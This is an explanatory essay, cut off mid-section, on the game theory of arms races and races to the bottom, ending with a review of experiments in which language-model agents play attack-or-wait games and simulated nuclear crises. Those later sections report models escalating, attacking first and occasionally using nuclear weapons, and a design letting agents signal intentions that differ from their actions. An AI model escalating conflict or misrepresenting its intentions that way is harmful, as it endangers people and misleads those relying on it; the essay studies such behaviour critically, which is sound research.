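# Competitive races: their structural causes and whether AI agents fall into them

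## What makes a competition a race

A race is a competition in which each side's effort to get or stay ahead pushes the others to do more, with consequences all of them would rather avoid. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and governments have raced to lower tax rates. A simple example illustrates most of the theory. Two firms have finished similar products, and each can either test its product for a month or ship it now.

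Suppose the firms' profits, in millions, are as follows. If both firms test, they split the market with products that work, and each earns 3. If both ship now, they split the same market, but returns and repairs cost each firm 1, leaving 2. If only one ships now, it signs up most of the customers during the month and earns 4, while the firm that tests has almost nobody left to sell to and earns nothing. Each cell below lists Firm A's profit first.

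| | Firm B tests | Firm B ships now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A ships now | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by shipping. If B ships, A earns 0 by testing and 2 by shipping. Shipping pays better either way, so A ships. B faces the same payoffs and ships too, so each firm earns 2, when both would have earned 3 by testing. Nobody is being reckless, and the managers of both firms may prefer tested products.

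Shipping is a dominant strategy, a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. The outcome in which both ship is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone (a firm that went back to testing would fall from 2 to 0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is dominant for each player, yet all do worse when all defect than when all cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects in separate cells. The entry labels the payoffs temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, and any game with the order T > R > P > S qualifies. The payoffs here are 4 > 3 > 2 > 0. Because defecting is dominant,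 each player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose it, and firm A needs no opinion about B's plans or character.

In a race to the bottom, rivals give up something they all value, such as safety, standards, honesty or margin, to gain an advantage. In an arms race, rivals build up the means to harm or coerce one another, often because each side's precautions look like threats to the other. Some races also have a finish line, with a prize for whoever reaches it first.

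When firms compete by making a better product, one firm's effort puts pressure on the others, but customers get the better product and the firms may well earn back what they spent. In a price war, the sellers are in much the same trap as the two firms above, since each would earn more if all of them held their prices. But buyers gain, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats price wars as a problem for companies that has mostly positive effects on consumers. Antitrust law forbids sellers from agreeing to end a price war. When firms skip tests, however, customers and sometimes bystanders bear part of the harm. An agreement between rivals can therefore serve the public or form a cartel, and the rivals' own payoffs don't show which. An agreement can also be limited to safety. As Askell and colleagues point out, companies that agree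 to keep up their safety spending can still compete over research.

### Changing one number

Now suppose buyers can tell a tested product from an untested one. A firm that ships alone still gets its early month, but many customers return their purchases when the tested rival appears, so the firm earns 2 instead of 4. Nothing else in the table changes.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B ships now |
|---|---|---|
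| Firm A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm A ships now | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by testing if B tests, and still does best by shipping if B ships. Neither firm has a dominant strategy any more, and the game has two equilibria, one where both test and one where both ship. Both firms prefer the first. This is an assurance game, in which restraint is best if the other side is restrained too, but worse than racing if the other side races. It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

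Whether A should test now depends on what it expects B to do. If B tests with probability p, testing earns A 3p on average and shipping earns 2 regardless, so A should test if p is above two thirds. In the original table, testing would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible, so A does better by shipping even if it is certain that B will test.

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust without a change in the payoffs achieves nothing among players who care only about their own score. In an assurance game, the payoffs already favor cooperation if players have a reason to believe each other, which inspections or a record of kept promises can supply. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five things that make cooperation more likely. The other four are changes to the payoffs: a higher value for mutual restraint, a smaller loss for whoever is restrained alone, a smaller gain for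 whoever defects alone, and a worse result when everyone defects. They suggest that drug makers, who also profit from being early, have mostly avoided a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market change their payoffs by making them pay for more of the harm they cause.

A current dispute about AI depends largely on the payoff for racing alone, shown in the lower left corner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. That case assumes the payoffs in the first table. They then lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. With this change alone, racing would still be the dominant strategy, since 1 is more than the 0 from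 holding back while the other side races. But they also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right in the strict sense, but only narrowly. Their payoff of 3 for racing alone equals the payoff for mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the other side races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back does better by racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes games with such a tie as weak prisoner's dilemmas. In a real assurance game, the payoff for racing alone would have to be below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. Much of their case rests on the claim, which is not in the table, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

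*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to artificial superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. It argues that racing invites a pre-emptive attack from a nuclear-armed rival, and that a side that wins without being attacked could still lose control of the system or see a few people at home use it to seize power. If this is right, each side would do better under mutual restraint than by winning alone. That conclusion depends on how bad winning alone would be, and nobody has data on that.

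### Playing more than once

Firms rarely meet only once. Suppose the two bring out a new product every year and each can see what the other did the year before. A firm can then punish a rushed product with rushed products of its own. If both know that there will be exactly ten years, however, the threat collapses, by an argument that game theorists call backward induction:

1. In year ten there is no future left in which to punish anyone, so the firms are back in the one-off game and both ship.
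2. In year nine both know that they will ship in year ten whatever happens now. Restraint can't buy anything, so both ship.
3. The same reasoning applies to year eight, then to year seven, and so on back to the first year.

This argument starts from a known last round, so it doesn't apply when the horizon (the number of rounds a game lasts, and what the players know about it) is uncertain. Suppose each year has a nine in ten chance of being followed by another, so the firms expect ten years on average but never know which year will be the last. Each firm either ships untested every year or plays tit for tat, testing in the first year and then copying what its rival did the year before. Two tit-for-tat firms expect 30 each, and two firms that always ship expect 20 each. When a firm that always ships faces one that plays tit for tat, it expects 22 (4 in the first year, then 2 a year) and its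 rival expects 18.

Those four totals form an assurance game, in which each firm does best by matching its rival's strategy, whether that is tit for tat or constant shipping. A firm needs to see only a one in five chance that its rival will show restraint before restraint becomes the better bet. If the chance of another year falls below one half, constant shipping is the better choice even against tit for tat, and the firms face the dilemma again.

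Repetition therefore makes restraint possible but not certain. A game repeated in this way has equilibria at every level of cooperation, including none, a result known as the folk theorem. Mistakes also reduce cooperation. When two tit-for-tat players each make occasional mistakes in a long game, a single mistake sets off a chain of retaliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that their average payoff falls to what they would get by choosing each move with a coin toss. With the firms' numbers, that is 2.25 a year instead of 3.

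Backward induction also predicts more defection than people show. People play long games with a fixed end much as they play games with an uncertain end, except in the last few rounds. The argument holds only if each player is sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. Even a slight suspicion that the other player might cooperate irrationally can make cooperating worthwhile.

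### Blaming the game or the players

The explanations so far are structural, meaning they derive the race from payoffs, information, timing and the number of players. The everyday alternative is a dispositional explanation, which says that rivals race because they are aggressive or greedy, or because they have misjudged the situation. Both can be true of the same race, and an observer who sees only that two firms are shipping untested products can't tell whether one or both apply.

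An experiment can test whether the game or the players cause a race. One way is to keep the game and change the players. If cautious people, bold people and computer programs all end up racing, the game is probably the cause; if only some of them race, the players probably are. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) does this by giving language models an AI-race game from an earlier experiment. Another way is to change the game and keep the same players. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses FAIRGAME, a framework in which language models play games with different payoffs. Among other things, it examines whether models cooperate more or less when every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma is scaled up or down by the same factor. This scaling preserves the order of the payoffs, so the structural account predicts no change in behaviour, and any change that does occur must come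 from the players.

A player who defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma reveals very little about themselves, because any self-interested player would do the same. A player reveals more by showing restraint in that game, or by racing in an assurance game with a trustworthy partner.

Players in the same competition can in effect be playing different games, depending on whether they consider one round or the whole race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes two companies that choose between a Safe and an Unsafe way of working in each round. Unsafe is the dominant choice in every round, as defection is in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, though, a single round pays both companies more if both choose Unsafe (2 each) than if both choose Safe (1 each). The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because each Unsafe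 choice adds to the risk that a company loses all its earnings. Two companies that always choose Safe expect to earn 59 each. Two that always choose Unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss, so they do worse than the Safe pair if the risk of loss is above about 13 per cent.

### How a language model plays a game

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Experimenters turn it into a player, called a language-model agent, by running it in a loop with a second program. The second program writes a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the history so far, and the model replies in text. The second program then parses the reply to find the chosen action, works out the payoffs, updates the state of the game and writes the next prompt.

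The details of these experiments vary a good deal, and their effects can be mistaken for a model's disposition. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) labels the two actions Blue and Yellow, does not name the game, and requires a single-letter reply. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model sees the most recent rounds, is told there is a 99% chance of another, and may reason for up to 500 words before it answers. In the ten-round game of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program records a defection whenever a reply is still unreadable after one retry, so a model that merely garbled its answers would look hostile. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the names of the actions accounted for much of the behaviour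 in a prisoner's dilemma, while deleting a sentence that revealed the equilibrium changed nothing.

Many of these experiments use self-play, in which copies of the same model play one another. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma against one's own replica, a case philosophers have long disagreed about. Some hold that a player should cooperate, since the replica will do whatever the player does. Others reply that the player's choice cannot cause the replica's, so defecting still gives the better outcome. Whichever view is right, a model that shows restraint towards its own copy may not show it towards a stranger.

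## How mutual fear produces arms races

Governments sometimes arm against a neighbour that has nothing they want, because they fear what it might do with its own weapons. The neighbour sees the new weapons, grows more afraid and arms too. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled this process with a pair of equations.

### Richardson's equations

Let x be the arms of country A, y the arms of country B, and t the time in years. Then:

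dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which A's arms grow. It depends on three terms:

- ky is A's reaction to B's arms. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* interprets k and l as mutual fear.
- ax is the drag of A's own arms, which cost money and wear out the public's patience. Richardson called this fatigue.
- g is A's grievance, meaning whatever would make A arm even if neither side had a single weapon. It is negative if A is well disposed towards B.

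In the second equation l, b and h play the same parts for B.

Suppose a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, and both countries start with no arms. At first, grievance alone makes each country add arms at a rate of 1 a year. When each has 2, fear adds 1 a year, grievance adds 1 and fatigue subtracts 2, so the build-up stops. If each had 3, fatigue would outweigh the other two terms and both would cut back towards 2.

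If k and l rise to 1.2 and the other values stay the same, both countries keep building. When each has 2 units of arms, fear adds 2.4, grievance adds 1 and fatigue subtracts only 2. Every extra unit on both sides adds 1.2 through fear but subtracts only 1 through fatigue, so fatigue never offsets the other two. Each country has about 9 units after five years and about 32 after ten.

The race settles if ab is greater than kl. If B holds one more unit, the level at which A would come to rest rises by k/a. That increase raises B's own resting level by l/b times as much, or kl/ab units. In the first example this is a quarter of a unit, so successive increases shrink toward zero. In the second it is 1.44 units, so each increase is larger than the last.

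Whether a race escalates without limit therefore depends on how strongly both countries react. A very nervous country with k = 2 still reaches a stable level opposite a calm one with l = 0.4, since the product is 0.8. Adding a third country can also upset a balance. Suppose three countries each have fatigue of 1 and react to each of the others with strength 0.6. Any two of them alone would reach a stable level, but when all three compete, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, and the race escalates without limit.

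Grievance sets the level of arms at which a stable pair settles. In the fearful pair with k = l = 1.2, it matters more because it helps determine whether the countries disarm or race. If both are well disposed (g = h = −1), they will disarm if they start with 4 each and race if they start with 6 each. As in the assurance game, either outcome is possible, depending on how many arms the countries start with.

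### The security dilemma

Richardson's equations don't explain why one country's arms should frighten another that means no harm. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines it as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Unlike window bars, which protect a house without threatening the neighbours, a navy built to protect a state's shipping can also be used to blockade other countries.

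Britain and Germany had this problem before the First World War, when each government could see the threat in the other's ships more easily than in its own. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. He concluded that Germany didn't need such a fleet. But Jervis points out that Germany had colonies and overseas trade that the British navy could seize in any quarrel.

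By 1912 Britain and Germany had naval targets that could not both be met. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, wanted 60 per cent more dreadnoughts (the new type of battleship) than Germany had. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, wanted two for every three British ones. If Germany had 20, Britain would want 32, but then Germany would want 21 and Britain would want 34. The product of the two ratios is 1.07, just over Richardson's limit of 1. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts in service, counting battlecruisers, and Germany had 17, roughly the lead Britain had wanted.

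Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he splits into two questions. One is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it needs to spend well under a dollar, each reaction is smaller than the increase that provoked it, and the build-up levels off, much as it does in Richardson's stable case. The other is whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has or to wait. This matters less for the arms race than for the danger of war in a crisis.

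The second variable is whether others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening anyone, and an aggressor gives warning by what it buys. Together the two variables produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors, and the dilemma is at its worst | Each side's arms still worry the other, but modest forces are enough |
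| **Arms can be told apart** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but conquest is still possible and defence may cost too much | Peaceful states have little reason to race |

Few weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, a seemingly defensive weapon, to cover its troops. Fortifications are easier to classify because they can't move. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet would then be too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have no strong bases from which to attack Japan.

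Jervis argues that nuclear weapons work like an advantage for the defence, even though nobody can defend against them. A state that can strike back after any attack is fairly safe whatever its rival builds, and protecting that ability costs far less than threatening it. He put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at under one per cent of national product.

Governments act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they have often been wrong. Before 1914 most decision-makers remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected the attacker to win. They raised military budgets sharply in response to each other, committed to allies in advance and feared being second to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Between the wars Britain and France expected defenders to keep winning, so they felt less need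 to react to German rearmament.

Later work disputes the idea that a stronger defence always helps. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that the worst case is when attack is moderately easy. States then need heavy armaments to deter attack, and the wars that do happen are longer and more destructive. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but short and small. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, finds that if defence is clearly better than attack, greedy states buy defensive arms too, so buying them no longer proves that a state is peaceful.

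### How a small suspicion spreads

Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but people who do think can still end up in a race. Jervis treats the security dilemma as an assurance game, so two governments that knew each other's payoffs should be able to agree on restraint. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, work out what happens when each government is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs.

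Two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets a payoff of 0. Building costs c. A government that stays unarmed while the other builds loses d, and one that builds alone gains a small advantage μ, for a net payoff of μ − c. The cost c includes political and moral costs, so it differs between governments, and each knows only its own. A government whose cost lies between μ and d prefers mutual restraint but would rather build than stay unarmed while the other builds. A government whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does.

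For example, let d be 10 and μ be 0.4, and let the cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. The chance that the other side is bound to build is then 5 per cent. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The 5 per cent of governments with costs below 0.4 build.
2. Every other government now faces at least a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. That makes building worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.88, which is 11 per cent of them.
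3. With an 11 per cent chance that the other side builds, building pays up to a cost of 1.46, which covers 18 per cent.
4. The next steps bring the share to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to everyone.

The two governments go through all of this reasoning before either has built anything. Each then builds, even though it is 95 per cent sure that the other would prefer mutual restraint.

The exact requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that F(c) × d must be at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is c or less. In the example, F(c) × d is 1.25c, so the condition holds. When it holds, the only equilibrium is for every government to build, however unlikely the bound-to-build governments are, as long as their probability is above zero.

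The condition fails if governments with low arming costs are rare enough. Suppose 5 per cent have costs below 0.4, as before, but nearly all the others have costs above 4. A 5 per cent risk justifies building only at costs below 0.88, and hardly any government has a cost between 0.4 and 0.88, so the fear stops spreading. Everyone building is still an equilibrium, but so is restraint by nearly everyone. An earlier model by Andrew Kydd had only greedy states and security seekers. A few greedy states could not start a chain of fear in that model, because there were no states in between to pass it on.

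The uncertainty also has to be large and mutual. If both sides know each other's costs fairly precisely, or if one side's preferences are public knowledge, restraint is still possible.

The size of d, the loss from being caught unarmed, also matters. Jervis thinks fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and the example supports this. If d is 6 instead of 10, the same steps stop at about 17 per cent of governments. Britain was an island and hard to hurt, so after the Napoleonic Wars it could wait for a troublemaker on the Continent to show its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics.

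### Talking before arming

Suppose each government can send a message before it decides whether to arm. Economists call such messages cheap talk because nobody enforces the promises in them. Each government wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so each has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious arrangement, in which governments with low arming costs admit to being hawks and the rest call themselves doves, always ends in an arms race.

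A stranger arrangement works, in which the governments with the lowest costs and the large majority with higher costs all say they are doves. Only a small group in between, with fairly low costs, say they are hawks. If both governments say they are hawks, neither builds. If one says it is a hawk and the other says it is a dove, both build. If both say they are doves, those in the higher-cost majority refrain and those with the lowest costs build.

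The in-between governments accept a greater risk of facing an armed rival in exchange for certainty, because they care most about matching what the other side does. Fear had spread from the toughest governments to the slightly less tough, and so on. When the in-between governments identify themselves, fear can no longer spread through them to the remaining doves. If the governments that are bound to build are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

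The protection is incomplete because a peaceful government sometimes stays unarmed when facing a tough one that lied, and no arrangement based on talk alone can rule this out without bringing back the race. There are also equilibria in which both sides ignore the messages, and one in which they listen but mutual restraint happens only about half the time. We can't tell from the theory which equilibrium real governments would reach.

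Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the model with two British attempts at a naval agreement with Germany. In 1912 Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, but Germany took a hard line and naval building continued. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet, and later broke the agreement. They classify the British in 1912 as sincere doves and Hitler as an insincere one, but they do so with hindsight.

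### When neither side can promise peace

Talk helps only if the underlying game is an assurance game. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes how war can start without any uncertainty about motives. Two gunslingers know each other's preferences. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Tit for tat can't help either, because a player who has been killed can't retaliate in the next round.

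The same commitment problem can arise between states when striking first improves the chance of winning. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.3 if it waited for B to attack, and war costs each side a tenth of what they are fighting over. A will attack unless a peaceful settlement gives it at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the total. B will attack unless the settlement leaves A with at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. No division satisfies both, although both would be better off splitting the total in half peacefully. In general, no settlement can hold if striking first raises A's probability of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs.

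Fearon doubts that this extreme case describes many real wars. European leaders in July 1914 overestimated the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years and worried about being second only late in the crisis. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides would keep. If the odds were 0.55 and 0.45, both sides would keep any settlement that gave A between 0.45 and 0.55. If the disputed thing were hard to divide, every possible settlement could easily fall outside so narrow a range.

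Shifting power creates another commitment problem, even when there is no advantage in striking first. Suppose A and B have equal chances of winning a territory worth 100 today, and a war would cost each of them 10. If B fights now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40. In a few years A will be strong enough to win four times out of five. B could then expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war, while A could expect 80 − 10 = 70, so A would rather fight than let B have more than 30. Even 30 is worse for B than fighting now, unless the years in between are worth a great deal to it. A would promise B a larger share to avoid a war today, but once A is strong it has no reason to keep the promise.

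This argument applies to races whose winner might gain a lasting advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses it to argue for a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. The argument works only if the state falling behind believes that its rival is close to a decisive lead and that an attack would stop the rival from gaining it.

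### Fear or ambition

The argument up to the gunslingers assumes that most states want to be left alone. On this spiral account, fear causes arms races and reassurance is the remedy. The deterrence account starts from states that want to expand. They see other states' restraint as an opportunity, so a strong defence keeps the peace. During the Cold War, the two accounts led to opposite advice about the Soviet Union.

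Each account draws on a different world war. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* cites Grey's view that the arms race had made war inevitable in 1914, which the peacemakers of 1919 shared enough to make disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. The 1930s seemed to support the opposite view, since Britain, France and the United States had failed to outbuild Germany, Italy and Japan. Jervis, who did much to develop the spiral account, accepts that the opposite view fits Germany. Germany was not content with its borders, and he thinks both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications if it had been.

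A government usually can't tell what a rival wants by looking at its arms, because a frightened state and a greedy one may buy the same weapons. It also has to know how the rival will respond to toughness. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that if conflict does little harm and the first mover gains a lot, aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive, as in the spiral account. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to back down, as in the deterrence account. In this model, the same policy between the same two governments could keep the peace in one period and provoke a war in another if those conditions changed.

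### The historical record

Richardson tested his equations on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as it would in an unstable race, and he took this as support for his equations. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains that the test is weak because spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry and officials pushed it up for their own reasons, or if both countries were reacting to a third. Historians can't rerun 1914 with the same weapons and different ministers, but experimenters can make that kind of change when they put language-model agents into a simulated crisis.

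Richardson's equations are hard to test partly because he was vague about what they mean. The coefficient a could stand for fatigue, the speed at which a country moves towards the arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia, and each interpretation implies different values. Results also depend on the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the form of the equations. Smith finds limited evidence that countries react to each other in the stable way the equations describe.

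India and Pakistan looked like the best case of two countries reacting to each other's military spending. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted this pattern fairly well, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Jervis's argument about nuclear weapons would predict this change, although one pair of countries can't establish that the argument is right.

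The evidence that arms races lead to war is also mixed. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had overlooked some. In 1979 Michael Wallace claimed a strong link between arms races and war. Critics objected to his choice of cases, and other researchers could not replicate the study.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, ask whether any link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. A border dispute, for instance, could lead two countries both to arm and to fight, without the arming causing the war. Governments that expect a war also arm for it. Most researchers now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether the races cause wars or are only a symptom of rivalry.

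Even the Anglo-German race only partly supports Grey's view. Jervis notes that submarines, mines and coastal guns had made it hopeless to attack a fleet in its harbour. In August 1914 both navies prepared to defend themselves, and the pressure to strike first came from the armies.

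## Language-model agents in security dilemmas and simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to see whether language models fall into arms races. Language-model agents ran eight invented countries, each with a history and goals that resembled those of a real one, for 14 simulated days. Every day, each agent wrote private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which included trade agreements, disarmament, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The agents could also send messages. A separate model summarised the consequences for the agents to read the next day.

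Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with the same model playing all eight countries in each run. They gave each run an escalation score based on the severity of the countries' actions. All five models escalated in some form, with sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Most escalated even in a "neutral" scenario, where no country had attacked another beforehand. Countries tended to arm in response to one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

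Those models are several generations old, so the results are historical. The design also leaves the cause of the escalation unclear. Only the opening events of the neutral scenario were neutral, and some countries still wanted to overturn the world order while others wanted to keep it. A rising score could reflect mutual fear, the ambitions that the experimenters wrote into the prompts, or a model's tendency to continue such stories in the usual way.

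### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game with almost no story. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking while the other does nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. The program stops after ten periods, but the agents do not know this limit.

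Three other versions each change one thing. The first adds a third player, the second tells the agents that there will be exactly ten periods, which was true all along, and the third lets them post public messages. Copies of the same model played one another, and each model played 20 games of each version, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war, meaning that at least one agent attacked at some point. The rates for single models were calculated from Chupilkin's totals with and without each model.

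| | Baseline | Three players | Known ten periods | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

In the baseline game, the outcome depended heavily on which model was playing. Two copies of GPT-5 almost always went to war and two copies of Sonnet never did, although they had the same payoffs and information. When the agents knew which period would be the last, this difference disappeared, and Sonnet went to war in all 20 of its games. Chance also played a part, since only one of the two identical agents attacked in 25 of the 52 baseline wars.

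A third player makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. Here the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 per cent in the baseline games to 62 per cent in the three-player games. Some of the written explanations mention the extra risk that somebody would defect first.

Most of the wars began in the first period: 51 of the 52 baseline wars, 59 of the 65 wars among three players and 60 of the 80 wars with a known end. An agent that attacks in the first period has seen nothing of its opponent's behaviour, so these wars can't be spirals of the kind Richardson's equations describe, and the agents couldn't arm in any case. The agents were closer to Fearon's gunslingers. In one game, GPT-5 explained that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff.

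The agents' explanations warrant some caution because the prompt's response format puts the action first, then the message, then the reasoning. A model that answered in that order wrote its explanation after making its choice.

### What the ranking leaves out

The ranking is that of a prisoner's dilemma, so attacking is the dominant strategy in a single period. Over several periods, a sensible player's choice also depends on how much further peace is worth, which the ranking doesn't show.

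In a repeated version of the two firms' game, agents collect the same payoffs (4, 3, 2 and 0) every period until one attacks. An agent that attacks a peaceful partner gets 4 and ends the game. If it expects just one more peaceful period, it does better by holding back, which earns 3 + 3 = 6. Attacking is still the better reply to an attack, so this is an assurance game.

Now suppose that the payoffs are 0 for peace, 1 for a surprise attack, −1 for each side in a mutual attack and −2 for being attacked. Attacking at once is then better whatever the other side does. Both sets of payoffs fit Chupilkin's prompt, so one model may attack and another hold back because they treat the prompt as different games, rather than because they differ in how much risk they accept.

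The same gap affects the most striking result, the 100 per cent rate of war when the end is known. The usual backward-induction argument does not hold here, because an attack in period nine also cancels period ten. With the firms' numbers, two agents who fully expect to attack each other in period ten each earn 3 + 2 = 5 by keeping the peace in period nine, against 4 for attacking first. Earlier periods favour peace even more strongly. Peace until period ten is therefore an equilibrium, and so is war in period one. The usual argument would hold only if a surprise attack earned more than 5.

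Gemini nevertheless reasoned backwards from period ten and concluded that the only rational strategy was to attack at the start. Chupilkin takes such reasoning as a sign that the agents respond to incentives as theory predicts. But Gemini may equally have learned a textbook argument and applied it to a game that the argument doesn't quite fit.

The 100 per cent war rate is partly expected, because attacking in period ten is dominant whatever the numbers, and a single attack counts as a war. But three quarters of these wars came in period one, which is surprising because people usually defect much later in long games. People might behave differently when one attack ends the game, but Chupilkin had no human players, so we can't tell.

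The prompt also calls the hostile action "ATTACK", and Chupilkin did not try other wordings. He argues that nobody can sample from all possible prompts, and that a small change in wording may create a different game. That is reasonable, but action names have changed behaviour a lot in other experiments, and testing two or three neutral versions would have shown whether they did so here.

### Messages that nobody had read

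Public messages cut the rate of war from 65 to 42.5 per cent. Agents used them to promise restraint, and some tried to set up rules. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise attack.

However, the timing makes it hard to attribute the drop in wars to the promises. Agents could see each message only in the following period, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in period one, before either agent had read a message. First-period wars fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 with messages, which accounts for the entire difference in wars between the two versions.

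Reassurance from the other side can't have prevented those 18 wars. The agents may have valued peace in the first period more because they would be able to talk afterwards, or the mention of a public channel may have made the exercise sound more cooperative. Messages also had little room to reduce conflict in later periods, since 28 of the 29 baseline games that got through period one in peace stayed peaceful without them. An experiment in which agents exchange messages before their first move would be a better test of cheap talk, and closer to the setting that Baliga and Sjöström analysed.

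### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, returns to a rich setting, with two nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair and one by each model against itself, for a total of 329 turns. A turn works as follows:

1. Each agent assesses the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement.
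2. It forecasts the opponent's next action.
3. It writes a signal, which is a public statement of what it intends to do, and separately chooses an action. The two need not match.
4. Both actions take effect together. The opponent sees the signal only afterwards, next to the action.

The agents choose from 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gives each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but shows the agents only the descriptions. Returning forces to their starting positions is numbered 0, full conventional war 100 and a tactical nuclear strike 450.

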